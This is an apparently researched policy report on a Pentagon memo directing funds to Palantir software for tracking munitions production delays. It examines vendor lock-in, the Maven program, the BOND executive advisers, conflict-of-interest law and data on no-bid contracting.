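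Payment by results works only if someone measures the starting point and keeps measuring, and the Navy has a poor record of doing so. Oakley reported that GAO reviewed the 15 costliest investments in the companies that build submarines and their parts, looking for a starting measurement, an expected result and evidence that officials had tracked progress. GAO found all of these for only a few investments, and just three files contained any monthly updates. A year earlier, senior Navy officials had told Congress that every investment had measurable goals.

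GAO's review probably didn't include ShipOS, because the list of investments GAO received ended in fiscal 2025 and the Navy announced ShipOS in December 2025. But the Navy put ShipOS under its Maritime Industrial Base program, which managed many investments of this kind. A good evaluation of ShipOS may still appear. If it showed that the valves arrived sooner, Feinberg's claim about munitions would be more believable, because the tasks are similar.

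### What a stated need would add

The evidence so far suggests that Palantir's software speeds up planning. Even if the software turned out to have a large effect on production, the department would still have to decide how much of it to buy and whether another product would work as well. Feinberg's memo gives little guidance on either decision.

Suppose the department wanted to be told within a day if any part for 13 types of missile was going to be more than 30 days late. It could count the factories to connect, reject features unrelated to late parts, and check after six months how many delays the software had caught. But with an order for "services", almost any work by Palantir would count as delivery, and the department might never find out that it had bought too much.

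The Pentagon had other companies to ask, including Exiger, which sells software for tracing supply chains and has a contract with Army Materiel Command, which keeps the Army supplied. Exiger's software covers munitions and missiles, among other things, according to Design & Development Today's *Exiger, Palantir Join Forces to Accelerate Operational Readiness*. It tracks several levels of suppliers, so it may reveal a problem at a small parts maker before the main contractor notices.

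Exiger is an imperfect example of a rival because it works with Palantir, and the Army planned to connect Exiger's software to Palantir's Vantage platform. The two might do different parts of the same job. That is a reason to compare them, since the department might need less of one if it already has the other.

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues more broadly that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested. It also questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data from privately owned systems to check their performance. Its main concern is software that picks targets, where a mistake can kill civilians. A mistaken warning about a late missile part does far less damage, so the department could reasonably accept weaker evidence that software giving such warnings works, though it would still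 need a way to count the mistakes.

### How a customer becomes dependent

A department can choose Palantir for good reasons and find it hard to leave a few years later. Economists call this lock-in, and it usually builds up through ordinary work rather than any single decision.

One factory might record a missile's guidance unit under a part number, another under a serial number and a third under its maker's name. Engineers have to tell the software that all three records refer to the same unit. Staff can usually export the original records, but the links between them may be in a form that a competitor's product can't read, in which case a new supplier would have to redo much of the matching.

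Next, people build their work around the product. An office might set up an automatic alert for late shipments, a screen for approving substitute parts and a weekly report to the under secretary. After a year it could have hundreds of these, some of them undocumented. Staff learn to use the product and teach new recruits. Switching to a rival's product, even a better one, could slow everyone down for months. The new product would also need fresh security approval to run on military networks, as Britain's Ministry of Defence said in a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site.

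All this affects the price. A customer that cares only about cost will stay until the supplier charges more than a rival's price plus the cost of switching:

**Highest price per year = rival's price per year + (cost of switching ÷ years over which the customer spreads it)**

Suppose a rival would charge $20 million a year and switching would cost $30 million. A customer comparing total costs over three years would stay with its present supplier at any price up to $30 million a year. If another year of custom work raised the cost of switching to $60 million, the limit would rise to $40 million a year, even though the software was no better.

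The number of years matters just as much. With a switching cost of $60 million, an official who looked only eight months ahead would stay at any price up to $110 million a year. Each renewal could be the right choice over eight months, which is too short to recover the cost of switching. Yet a few renewals could cost far more than switching once. Feinberg's first period is just under eight months, so it would be sensible to compare suppliers over the full time to the end of 2028 before renewing.

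Lock-in has limits. The Army enterprise agreement fixes prices, and Palantir has good reason not to anger a government that supplies more than 40% of its revenue. The Navy has also tried to limit its dependence on Palantir. Shipyards will keep their existing systems while ShipOS collects data from them, a Navy spokesperson says in *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025). Other companies' tools can be added if they meet the Navy's standards for security and interoperability.

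That protects the original records, so a shipyard could drop ShipOS without losing its data. But the Navy might not be able to move the links and workflows that users had built on top of those records. When other companies connect their products to Palantir's platforms, as Exiger has, the platforms become more useful but also harder to replace.

### The Maven memo of March 2026

Feinberg had earlier named a Palantir product and still been clear about what the department was getting. When he ordered on 9 March that the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders identify targets, become a program of record, he also said who would be in charge of it. According to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters report in the Business Standard, he gave the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, 30 days to hand oversight of the system to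 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the Army would handle future contracts with Palantir.

This looks like a real department-wide standard. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a region or for a particular type of mission, already used Maven. If the system failed, Congress would know which office to question. In August, by contrast, Feinberg assigned the task of finding money but did not say who would be responsible for the software. Two more sentences, naming the product and the office in charge of it, would have made the memo much clearer.

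The March memo wasn't a model of open buying, though. The published passages don't mention a comparison with other products, and a program of record makes a system harder to drop. Maven's cost has also climbed quickly:

- In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.
- In May 2025 it raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. Toh and Ayoub describe planned spending of nearly that amount through 2029.
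- For fiscal 2027 alone, it asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to give more people access, DefenseScoop reports.

One year's request is therefore larger than the ceiling that was meant to last several years. Commanders may find the system useful and want it for more of their staff, or the department may have trouble refusing a higher bill for software that every command relies on. The totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the price per user would help if the department published it.

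By standardizing on Maven, the department also came to rely on whichever AI companies Palantir had chosen, and could inherit their problems. In March, Maven used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which the Pentagon had recently declared a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on the model's use.

Still, the Maven request is in the budget, where Congress can question it, cut it or add conditions. Nobody outside the department can yet do the same with the $243.9 million, because Feinberg didn't link it to any budget line.

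### When Palantir was the company left out

Palantir itself has sued agencies that chose a system without considering its product. In 2016 it sued the Army over plans to pay for a new, custom-built version of the Distributed Common Ground System, which soldiers use to combine and analyze intelligence. According to Sacra's *Palantir Opens Commercial Procurement Pathway*, the dispute was over whether the Army could combine a data platform with years of custom work in one development program, or first had to check seriously whether a commercial product could do most of the job.

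The Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir that October, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2018. The judge ordered the Army to do the market research properly before going ahead, but did not order it to buy from Palantir. Palantir then bid against an established defense contractor and won the work, which could be worth more than $800 million over ten years, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*.

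Palantir made a similar argument in 2026 against the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had spent eight years developing a system called MARS to replace a Cold War database. In a filing described in Axios' *Scoop*, Palantir claimed that the agency was wasting money and breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product. The agency replied that MARS already consisted mostly of commercial software. If so, the dispute was more about which commercial products the agency should use and who should assemble them than about whether to use commercial or custom software.

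GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2026), a docket entry posted on 27 August, lists a Palantir protest against the agency as dismissed. This is almost certainly the same case. The entry gives no reason, and a dismissal doesn't necessarily mean that Palantir's argument was wrong. GAO also dismisses protests that arrive too late, fall outside its powers, or no longer matter because the agency has changed its plans. The agency may have changed its plans here, since a senior national security official had told Axios to expect quick action so that "any company that wants to compete is given a fair chance".

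A rival couldn't simply reuse Palantir's legal argument against Feinberg's memo. The Army lost because it had not properly considered commercial products. Palantir's software is a commercial product, so the department could meet that duty and still buy only from Palantir. A rival would have to rely on the general competition rules instead.

However, the reasoning behind Palantir's lawsuit does apply. Palantir argued that officials can't know they have the best answer if they haven't looked at what is for sale, and this is just as true when they start with Palantir. The company could reply that the department has already seen its munitions software at work, which is better evidence than sales material. That would be a fair point about Palantir's product, but it wouldn't show how other companies' products compare.

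The department could have done market research without a long contest. It could have described the delays it wanted to detect, asked which companies could detect them, and given two or three of those companies the same old production records to see which product found the late parts first. Palantir might well have won, as it did when the Army compared products for battlefield intelligence and again when the Army bought ammunition software about six weeks after Feinberg's memo.

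## Business executives inside Pentagon purchasing and conflicts of interest

The department's only public explanation of the memo refers to BOND, its program for business executives, which was less than six months old when Feinberg issued the memo. If people in the program helped choose Palantir, it matters who they were and whether they stood to gain, but the department has disclosed neither.

### How BOND works

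Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Business Operators for National Defense (BOND) on 13 February 2026 in a video on social media. He blamed a "bureaucratic maze" for slow production and late deliveries, according to *Pentagon Recruits Business Operators for National Defense*, a client note from the law firm Baker Botts. Under BOND, executives who had run large companies would work inside the department to speed up purchasing, expand American manufacturing and make supply chains more reliable.

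The department wants about 250 executives. Hegseth said at BOND's launch that the department had already "engaged" more than 100 industry experts, and that 72 former chief executives, operating officers and information officers were serving in it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Elite corporate 'patriots' parachute into Pentagon at taxpayers' peril*. The department must have recruited BOND's 72 first-day members before the launch or counted people who already worked there. Hegseth mentioned Microsoft and Tesla among the companies involved but did not publish a full list.

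The executives were to work with staff in five areas, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *War CIO Seeks Private Partners to Help Modernize Acquisition*. These include the acquisition and sustainment office and the comptroller's office, and Feinberg later told the heads of both to fund Palantir's services. BOND executives may therefore have worked alongside the people who had to find the money, though this doesn't show that any of the executives worked on the memo.

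The executives' legal status is unclear. Some could be temporary government employees. Others may be consultants, since a job notice on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site, says BOND's contracting officer should know how to manage "specialized consulting or credential agreements" with government-funded research centers. The main conflict-of-interest law covers government employees, including temporary ones, while consultants usually have only the terms of a contract to follow.

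Their pay is also unclear. Baker Botts writes of executives "volunteering", so some may be unpaid. The department asked Congress for $88 million for BOND in fiscal 2027, which would be $352,000 for each of 250 executives. Salaries are hard to estimate from that figure because the money would presumably also cover support staff, travel and security clearances.

BOND seems to belong to two Pentagon offices. A USAJOBS notice for a chief of staff places it in the office of the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and describes it as still in a "critical stand-up phase". But its deputy director, David Alfonso, reports to George Kollitides, director of the Economic Defense Unit, according to DefenseScoop. The under secretary's office may provide the staff and budget while Kollitides directs the work.

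Feinberg set up the Economic Defense Unit in 2026. Its main job is to invest $200 billion in American companies that the department considers critical to national security. Kollitides ran the defense business of Cerberus, Feinberg's former firm, from 2003 to 2012, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New DoD leader connected to firm that trained Khashoggi’s killers*. He also sat on the board of the security company in the headline, which says the training was defensive and unrelated to the murder. The matter has no apparent connection with Palantir.

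### What connects BOND to the memo

Two unnamed sources told DefenseScoop that BOND had influenced the memo. An unnamed department official then told the outlet that the memo "reflects our broader operational-level engagements hosted by" BOND. None of them described what part BOND played.

"Engagements" probably means meetings. In August, Breaking Defense's *Feinberg requested defense industry board members for briefing* reported that Feinberg had asked large defense companies to send board members to the Pentagon. Chief executives often talk to the department's leaders, but it is highly unusual for the department to summon board members. A department official said some board members had met officials through BOND. Two industry sources said the aim was to brief board members on how serious the threats to the United States were, so only those with security clearances could attend.

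The official told Breaking Defense that the talks were about "addressing procurement modernization and production scaling". The official who answered DefenseScoop's questions about Palantir said the department writes funding memos "to address procurement modernization and scaling". The wording is so similar that the second reply may be little more than the department's standard description of BOND, and of little use in explaining how this memo came about.

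Munitions delays would have been a natural subject for such meetings. Feinberg had been negotiating with manufacturers to double or quadruple production of weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile. He had also given companies 21 days to send him plans for faster deliveries. Software that showed which factories were running late would help him check whether the companies kept their promises.

BOND could have influenced the memo in several ways, and some would be much more troubling than others:

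- A director of a missile maker told officials that Palantir's software had revealed a parts shortage early. This would be useful evidence from a customer, provided that the director had no stake in Palantir.
- Palantir's own staff described the product at a meeting and asked for more money. That would be a sales pitch, which is legal and common.
- A BOND executive without any Palantir interest studied the delays and recommended the software. This is what the program is meant to do.
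- A BOND executive who owned Palantir shares recommended the spending. If the executive was a government employee, this could be a crime.

No public evidence favors one of these over the others. Nobody has said who proposed the figure of $243.9 million, whether Palantir attended a BOND meeting, or whether anyone with a financial interest in the company took part. Feinberg may also have decided before BOND was involved.

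Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, is also an Army officer through Detachment 201, a program that commissioned four technology executives to advise the Army. Detachment 201 is separate from BOND, and no published account places Sankar in the discussions behind the memo.

### Should executives advise on purchasing?

People who have run factories know things that purchasing officials often don't, such as how long it takes to qualify a new parts supplier or which promises a manufacturer is likely to break. Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, told Breaking Defense that he approved of Feinberg's meetings with board members. He expected directors to raise their own concerns, but questioned how much would change, because companies "still have to earn returns on their investments".

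Responsible Statecraft's article on BOND argues that contractors are a cause of waste, so giving them more influence will make it worse. Its main evidence is an older program that did the reverse, sending military officers to companies for a year. An officer placed at Enron pushed for changes that would help Enron win contracts, and one at SpaceX urged the government to give SpaceX more of them. Former participants were more than twice as likely as the average Pentagon official to later work for a military contractor.

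The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because officers who already wanted a business career may have been more eager to apply. The examples are more worrying. If officers came to favor a company that hosted them for a year, executives who spent decades at one could be at least as partial. However, the 72 people Hegseth counted were *former* executives, who no longer owe their employers loyalty but may still have shares or a pension.

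### Conflicts, appearances and ordinary advice

An official has a financial conflict of interest when a decision they work on could affect their own finances or those of certain people and organizations close to them. An appearance of a conflict exists when a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt the official's impartiality, even if no money was at stake. Ordinary industry advice is neither, because a company openly tells the government what it can make or what is slowing it down, and officials know whose interests it represents.

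The criminal law on financial conflicts of interest is 18 U.S.C. 208. A nominee for a senior Army post summarized it in an ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025), which oversees these rules, promising not to take part "personally and substantially" in any "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect a financial interest the nominee knew about.

An adviser can participate "substantially" by making a recommendation, without signing anything. A "particular matter" is one, such as a contract, that focuses on identifiable people or companies, or on a small group of them. An order to fund one named company would almost certainly qualify, while a plan to speed up all defense purchases normally would not.

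The law also treats certain other interests as the official's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, a current employer and a company with which the official is negotiating for a job. It doesn't count an adult child's investments.

An official with a conflict can sell the investment, stay out of the decision (recusal) or ask for a written waiver. Small holdings are exempt, according to another nominee's agreement from the Office of Government Ethics. The limit has long been $15,000 for publicly traded shares when the decision is about a specific company.

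A separate rule, 5 C.F.R. 2635.502, covers the appearance of partiality. A third nominee's agreement, also from the Office of Government Ethics, applies the rule to a former employer and says the nominee would stay out of matters involving that firm for a year after resigning. The department can still allow an official to take part if the need for the official's participation outweighs doubts about impartiality. Breaking this rule can lead to discipline but is not in itself a crime.

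These rules also cover "special government employees", whom an agency hires, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in a year. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Ethics Guide for SGEs* (2024) gives the example of a special employee who also works for a company that makes a weapon, and so may not join a discussion of whether the department should continue that weapons program. But special employees usually report their investments on confidential forms, so outsiders can't check whether they should have stayed out of a discussion.

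### An invented adviser

Suppose a retired factory executive joins BOND as an unpaid special government employee for 60 days. She owns $200,000 of shares in Northfield, a fictional publicly traded software company. The table changes one or two facts at a time.

| Situation | Can she take part? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She recommends spending $50 million on Northfield's software | No, unless she gets a waiver | The decision affects her shares |
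| She makes the same recommendation but owns only $10,000 of shares | Normally yes | Her holding is below the usual limit |
| She has sold her shares, but left Northfield's board four months ago | Not without permission | A reasonable person might doubt her impartiality |
| She suggests ways to shorten security checks for every supplier | Normally yes | The advice isn't about particular companies |
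| She works for Northfield, not the government, and describes its product at a meeting | Yes | Suppliers may promote their products |

In the first case, it makes no difference that she is unpaid, that somebody else signs the contract, or that she honestly believes Northfield's software is the best. The law is meant to spare the government from working out which of her motives mattered.

The amount she could gain depends on the company's size. If Northfield were worth $400 million, she would own 0.05% of it, and her share of a $50 million contract would be $25,000 before costs. If she had the same $200,000 in Palantir, which has a market value of $430 billion, her share of the memo's full $243.9 million would be about $113. If the news raised Palantir's share price by 1%, she would gain $2,000, but the contract would hardly change her wealth.

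The law would bar her in both cases, because the exemption depends on the value of her shares rather than on how much she could gain. With a company as large as Palantir, though, the hope of a job or a long friendship with its managers could influence an adviser more than a modest shareholding. The criminal law applies once job negotiations begin, but it doesn't cover friendship or a vague hope of a job.

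### What Feinberg has disclosed

The Next Web checked a database of Trump appointees' financial disclosures and found that Feinberg's do not list Palantir. Cerberus, which Feinberg ran until 2025, doesn't appear to own Palantir shares either. The Next Web based that on the firm's latest quarterly report of its US-listed holdings, which should include any sizable stake. Feinberg thus has no documented financial conflict involving Palantir, the company he named in the memo.

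The questions about Feinberg's finances concern Cerberus. He listed assets of at least $2 billion when Trump nominated him, and agreed to give up his stake in the firm. The law allowed him to do this partly by moving assets into trusts for his adult children, according to the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. Cerberus still provides his tax, accounting and health care services. Feinberg had promised to find other providers by April 2026, but the Pentagon approved his request to keep using Cerberus indefinitely.

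Feinberg pays Cerberus for these services, so they don't give him a share of its profits. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told ProPublica that the relationship creates at least the perception of a conflict. A Cerberus spokesperson replied that Feinberg had sold his stakes in the firm and its funds and had no part in its operations, and that ethics officials had approved the services in advance. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesperson, said Feinberg was fully complying with the law and called any claim to the contrary "fake news".

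Cerberus's military business makes Feinberg's relationship with the firm awkward. ProPublica counted at least four Cerberus companies among the more than 2,000 firms with awards under Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system whose head reports to Feinberg. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in her letter of 27 July that one of the four, NetCentrics, had since told her staff that its owners sold it in December 2024 and that Cerberus has no remaining interest. If so, the count falls to at least three. The department told ProPublica that Feinberg had no "direct responsibility" for Golden Dome purchases.

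In his ethics agreement, Feinberg promised to stay out of matters in which he knows Cerberus or a related company is a party. Warren asked him to extend that promise to his whole time in office and to cut his remaining ties. He had not answered an earlier letter she sent in April, according to *Warren Presses Deputy Defense Secretary on Conflicts of Interest* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The promise would have barred him from writing the "Funding Palantir" memo only if a Cerberus company was also involved, and there are no reports that one was.

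The Next Web found at least 100 administration officials in ProPublica's database who had invested in Palantir, and reports that President Trump's 2025 disclosure lists a holding of at least $1 million. The criminal conflict-of-interest law doesn't apply to the president. For the others, the size of the holding and their role in the decision would matter, and there is no evidence that any of them worked on the memo.

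### Warren's letter about BOND

Warren wrote to Feinberg again on 29 July 2026, this time about BOND. She also addressed the letter to David Lorch, a former Cerberus executive who runs the department's Office of Strategic Capital. She complained that there appeared to be no rules requiring the department to name BOND's participants or preventing them from acting in their own financial interest. Her office's *Warren Slams Department of Defense for Turning Over Contracting Office* (2026) also quotes an analyst who noted that the launch announcement did not specify which ethics checks would apply.

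This complaint is reasonable but narrower than the headline suggests, because the criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to temporary employees whether or not an announcement mentions it. The public lacks a list of the participants, their legal status and any decisions they have to stay out of. The department does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, and its later statements about BOND to DefenseScoop and Breaking Defense did not address these points.

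Warren's office also conflated BOND with a different program. The salaries of "up to $438,000" in its press release are for financiers joining the Office of Strategic Capital, which makes loans and investments. BOND places advisers beside officials who keep the legal authority to sign contracts, so the department has not turned its contracting over to bankers.

Warren had made a similar complaint in 2023, under President Biden, when she wrote that the Office of Strategic Capital lacked "sufficient guardrails" for its special government employees, according to Task & Purpose's *Senator Warren accuses Pentagon appointees of using position for “personal profit”*. In 2017, the administration was considering Feinberg, who was then running Cerberus, for a role finding savings in defense spending. The watchdog group POGO supported that goal but urged the White House to ensure that conflict-of-interest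 law covered him, because he owned part of a company that had national security contracts and could benefit from his work.

### The Alvarez and Marsal awards

The best-documented concern about Kollitides involves a different company, the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal Federal. *The Pentagon Gave $350 Million in Contracts to a Firm Closely Tied* (Davis and Faturechi, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that the department made two awards to the firm after he joined the Pentagon. The first was worth $67 million. The second, a no-bid contract awarded in June 2026 to advise Kollitides's office, was worth $281 million, more than three times the $88 million the department requested for BOND.

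Kollitides had long been a partner at Alvarez & Marsal Capital, a private equity firm affiliated with the consultancy. A securities filing in April still listed him as a senior adviser at the private equity firm, months after he started at the Pentagon. He left the firm after ProPublica began looking into his financial ties.

These facts could well lead a reasonable person to doubt his impartiality. Whether he had a financial conflict under the criminal law depends on other details, including whether he helped choose the consultancy, whether he or the private equity firm stood to gain from its contract, and whether he had a waiver. An adviser to one company doesn't necessarily share in the profits of another, even if the two have the same name and some of the same owners.

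The department signed both deals as other transactions, which come with less public disclosure than ordinary contracts. Experts told Davis and Faturechi that using this method for a no-bid consulting contract was extraordinary. Kollitides has described his time in government as a service to the country. The department's general defense is that its ethics framework is "rigorous", but Parnell said this in March about Feinberg and another official, three months before the larger award.

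HigherGov's *W519TC269A010* lists a smaller agreement with the same consultancy, from December 2025, to improve missile "throughput", or how quickly factories produce missiles. It was worth up to $39.8 million, and the record labels it "Competed". It may be an early version of the $67 million deal or a separate agreement. Judging by the record, the department committed about $32 million under it. The department had therefore hired consultants to help make missiles faster before Feinberg praised Palantir for explaining delays in munitions production. It has not said whether their work was related to his choice of Palantir.

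## Awards since the memo and the wider record of no-bid buying

Defense One wrote that Feinberg's memo "appears to be part of a trend in federal contracting", in which no-bid purchases make up a growing percentage of all awards. The percentage did grow, but it is a poor guide to purchases as large as the memo's. Gaps in the data could also explain most or all of the growth.

### Two shares that moved in opposite directions

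The percentages come from Washington Technology's *Sole-source awards are down, but their share of the pie is not*, an analysis of data from GovTribe, a sister company that tracks federal contracts. The analysis compares 1 January to 29 July 2026 with the same dates in 2025. This period is almost seven months, though Defense One calls it the first half of the year.

Noncompetitive awards rose from 12.6% to 14.8% of all federal awards by number, even though there were 20% fewer of them. Their share grew because the total fell faster, by 32%:

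**12.6% × 0.80 ÷ 0.68 = 14.8%**

For every 10,000 awards agencies made in 2025, 1,260 were made without competition and 8,740 with it. A year later, for every 10,000 awards in 2025, agencies made about 1,010 without competition and 5,790 with it. Both kinds fell, but competitive awards fell more steeply, by about 34%.

By value, however, the noncompetitive share fell from 25.3% of obligations in 2025 to 23.3% in 2026. On these figures, the average noncompetitive award was about 2.3 times as large as the average competitive one in 2025, but only 1.7 times as large in 2026. If there was a trend away from competition, it was probably in smaller purchases. Because Feinberg's maximum of $243.9 million is large, the share by value is the better comparison.

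Small purchases can dominate a count of awards. G2Xchange's *Rolling fiscal year totals from USAspending* lists about 1.63 million new awards by the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts and other supplies for the military, and about 12,400 by the Army. The logistics agency's average transaction was about $14,000, and it committed less money overall than the Army, $23.9 billion compared with $38.5 billion. If GovTribe counts these small purchases, a change in how the logistics agency orders parts could affect the government-wide percentage more than all of the Army's purchases.

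### The missing months of defense data

The Defense Department withholds contract reports from public view until 90 days after signature to reduce the risk to military operations, according to its guidance to buyers, *PGI 204.604 Responsibilities*. *About the Data* (2025), a guide to the government's spending site, USAspending, gives a wait of about five days for most other agencies.

A search on 29 July 2026 would therefore have found almost seven months of civilian awards but defense awards only up to about 30 April. The 2025 figures would have been complete for both. Washington Technology warned that defense reports lag, but only to explain why Iran war spending might not show up yet. It did not mention correcting for the missing months.

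The gap could matter a lot. In the invented example below, agencies buy in exactly the same way in both years, and defense accounts for three quarters of awards. The columns differ only because the 2026 column is missing the last 90 days of defense awards.

| | 2025 | 2026, as seen on 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| Defense awards | 7,500 | 4,286 |
| of which without competition | 600 | 343 |
| Civilian awards | 2,500 | 2,500 |
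| of which without competition | 660 | 660 |
| All awards | 10,000 | 6,786 |
| Share without competition | 12.6% | 14.8% |

Total awards appear to fall by 32% and noncompetitive awards by 20%, as Washington Technology found. I chose the split between defense and civilian awards to match those figures, so the example doesn't prove that the delay explains them. It does show that they could arise without any change in how agencies buy.

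The fall in the share by value is no more reliable. The ten largest noncompetitive buyers in 2025 were all defense organizations, so missing defense records would tend to lower that share. Noncompetitive spending by the top ten fell from $28 billion to $21 billion. But if the 2026 data covered only four of the seven months, an unchanged rate of spending would have produced about $16 billion, so the department may have spent more this way in 2026. This is only a possibility, because agencies don't spend evenly through the year and the 2026 top ten included the Coast Guard, whose data are not subject to the delay.

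Complete data would settle the matter, and anyone could repeat the comparison now, because the defense records for January to July 2026 had passed the 90-day limit by early December. The Federal Procurement Data System's *DoD Data Availability* warns that agencies keep correcting old entries, so the result might still shift slightly.

### What counts as an award without competition

A database can label an order from an existing contract as noncompetitive even if the agency made no new decision about competition. HigherGov lists the January 2026 order for "Operational Level - Palantir Licenses" as "Not Competed", the same label as the Army enterprise agreement it falls under. If GovTribe counts orders as awards, each license purchase under that agreement adds another noncompetitive award, even though the Army made a single decision in 2025 to negotiate only with Palantir. If it doesn't, the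 count may omit hundreds of millions of dollars in Palantir orders. Washington Technology refers to both "awards" and "contracting actions" and does not explain how it treated orders.

Other transactions, which are agreements outside most procurement law, may also be missing. Poulson (2025) reported in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access* that USAspending excludes them, although the separate procurement database includes them. A count based on USAspending would therefore omit the $281 million no-bid award to Alvarez & Marsal Federal, which exceeds the $243.9 million maximum in Feinberg's memo.

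### Palantir's own share

Palantir's own figures support critics' argument better than the government-wide trend does. The company has received $3.2 billion in federal contract obligations since 2024, according to GovTribe data in Defense One's article, about half of it without competition. That proportion is roughly twice the government-wide share by value.

The comparison is a little unfair to Palantir, because software is expensive to replace and agencies often renew it with the same supplier. Comparing Palantir with other large software companies would be a better test. The figure doesn't show whether Palantir's noncompetitive share is rising. The Army agreement could raise that share, since orders under it are labeled "Not Competed" even when they replace work Palantir first won competitively.

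### Palantir's defense awards since 4 August

News reports describe two substantial defense awards to Palantir since the date of the memo. Neither appears to be spending under it.

| Award | Amount for Palantir | Contract vehicle | Competition | Document linking it to the memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN production, announced 1 September | $127 million of a $192 million total | A delivery order; reports don't name the contract behind it | Palantir won the 2024 prototype deal against a rival; no report of a new contest | None known |
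| Ammunition management software, announced in mid-September | $48.1 million | Not named in reports | Yes, in three phases | None known |

TITAN, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, is a truck-mounted ground station that combines data from satellites, aircraft and other sensors to find targets for long-range weapons. The Army ordered eight systems for delivery over 18 months and gave the other $65 million to Anduril for hardware, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*.

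The two companies received separate orders, according to Smith (2026) in *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders*. Anduril's came under its own enterprise agreement with the Army, according to Soldier Systems, a military equipment site. Palantir's route is less clear. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir to Deliver TITANs to Army* reports that the company described its award only as a "prime agreement". The term "delivery order" suggests an existing contract, which could be Palantir's own enterprise agreement or one that grew out of the prototype work.

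Calling the TITAN order simply "no-bid" would be misleading because Palantir beat RTX, a much larger defense contractor, for the $178.4 million prototype deal in 2024. *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype* (Nesaw, 2024) describes that deal as an other transaction for ten systems. The Army may therefore not have needed another competition for production.

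The prototypes cost about $17.8 million each and the production systems about $24 million, although manufacturers often hope to make later units more cheaply. The increase doesn't show that the Army overpaid, because the two deals may not cover the same equipment and support. A second bidder for production would have made it easier to tell whether it did.

TITAN's timing and purpose also suggest that the award did not come from the memo. *ATI-inspired sprint yields new TITAN ISV prototype* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the Army was already preparing to decide on production in the first half of 2026. TITAN helps soldiers find targets, whereas Feinberg praised Palantir for helping the department understand why munitions were late.

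The ammunition contract is closer to Feinberg's subject, but Feinberg wrote about work that was already producing results. Terrill reports that Palantir has 12 months to develop the ammunition software and will then support it for five years. The contract is also unlikely to be a response to the memo, given its timing. The Army announced the winner in mid-September after a six-week selection, which must have begun by about the first week of August, after earlier planning.

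Together the two awards are worth $175.1 million to Palantir, equal to 72% of the memo's maximum. But the department has not yet committed most of that maximum, so adding up Palantir's new contracts would overstate how much has been committed under the memo.

### Where spending under the memo would appear

As of 8 December 2026, no public award notice, justification or spending record appears to mention the memo. How much this proves depends on how the department chose to spend the money.

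The department announces large contracts daily, and *205.303 Announcement of contract awards* sets the threshold at $9 million, so a new $243.9 million contract should be easy to spot. But for a contract that covers future orders, the department announces the estimated value once and does not report each order until the total passes that value. The Army agreement appeared in the daily list in August 2025 at $10 billion, so officials could place the whole $243.9 million under it without another announcement.

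An order of that size would not be unusual. The $270.1 million order for the Maven Smart System, which Voidly dates to March 2026, exceeded the memo's $243.9 million maximum. The Army can still choose to publicize an order, as it did with TITAN.

The 90-day delay also applies to the spending data. On 8 December the public could see defense contracts signed up to about 9 September, which covers only the first five weeks after the memo. USAspending publishes the department's account totals without the delay, but they don't name the companies that received the money.

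| What the department might have done | What the public should see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Signed a new sole-source contract on 30 September | Daily announcement | Around the date of award |
| | Justification, unless secrecy prevents it | By 14 October |
| | Contract data | From 29 December |
| Placed an order under the Army agreement on 20 August | Contract data | From 18 November |
| Placed the same order on 30 September | Contract data | From 29 December |
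| Placed the same order on 1 January 2027 | Contract data | From 1 April 2027 |
| Paid a weapons maker that uses Palantir as a subcontractor | The weapons maker's report, if it files one | By the end of the month after the subcontract |
| Not yet spent anything | Nothing | |

The lack of an announcement or a justification is fairly good evidence that the department did not sign one large new sole-source contract before the fiscal year ended on 30 September. It is weaker evidence against several small contracts, and almost no evidence about whether the department placed an order under the Army agreement. The department also had a reason to place such an order in September, because its 2026 money was about to expire. Any order from the last three weeks of that month would still not have been public in early December.

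Outdated entries on commercial tracking sites can add to the confusion. A copy of HigherGov's entry for the Army agreement, last modified in August 2025, shows $13.8 million in orders and a ceiling that is "0% Used". Orders had reached about $604 million by March 2026, according to later records. Someone relying on the old entry might conclude that the department had barely used the agreement.

Even a current record may not show whether an order is connected to the memo. *About the Data* warns that some award descriptions "lack meaningful information altogether". An order labeled as vaguely as the January one for licenses could be for tracking late missiles or for something else. An outsider would probably need the statement of work, the funding documents or confirmation from the department to connect it to the memo.

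Orders signed on the last day of fiscal 2026 are due to become public on 29 December, and the data may then narrow the possibilities. A large new Palantir order from September, placed by the acquisition office or another headquarters office and running to 31 March 2027, would be a strong candidate for an order placed under the memo. Any order signed in 2027 would not appear in the public data until after the memo's first funding period had ended.
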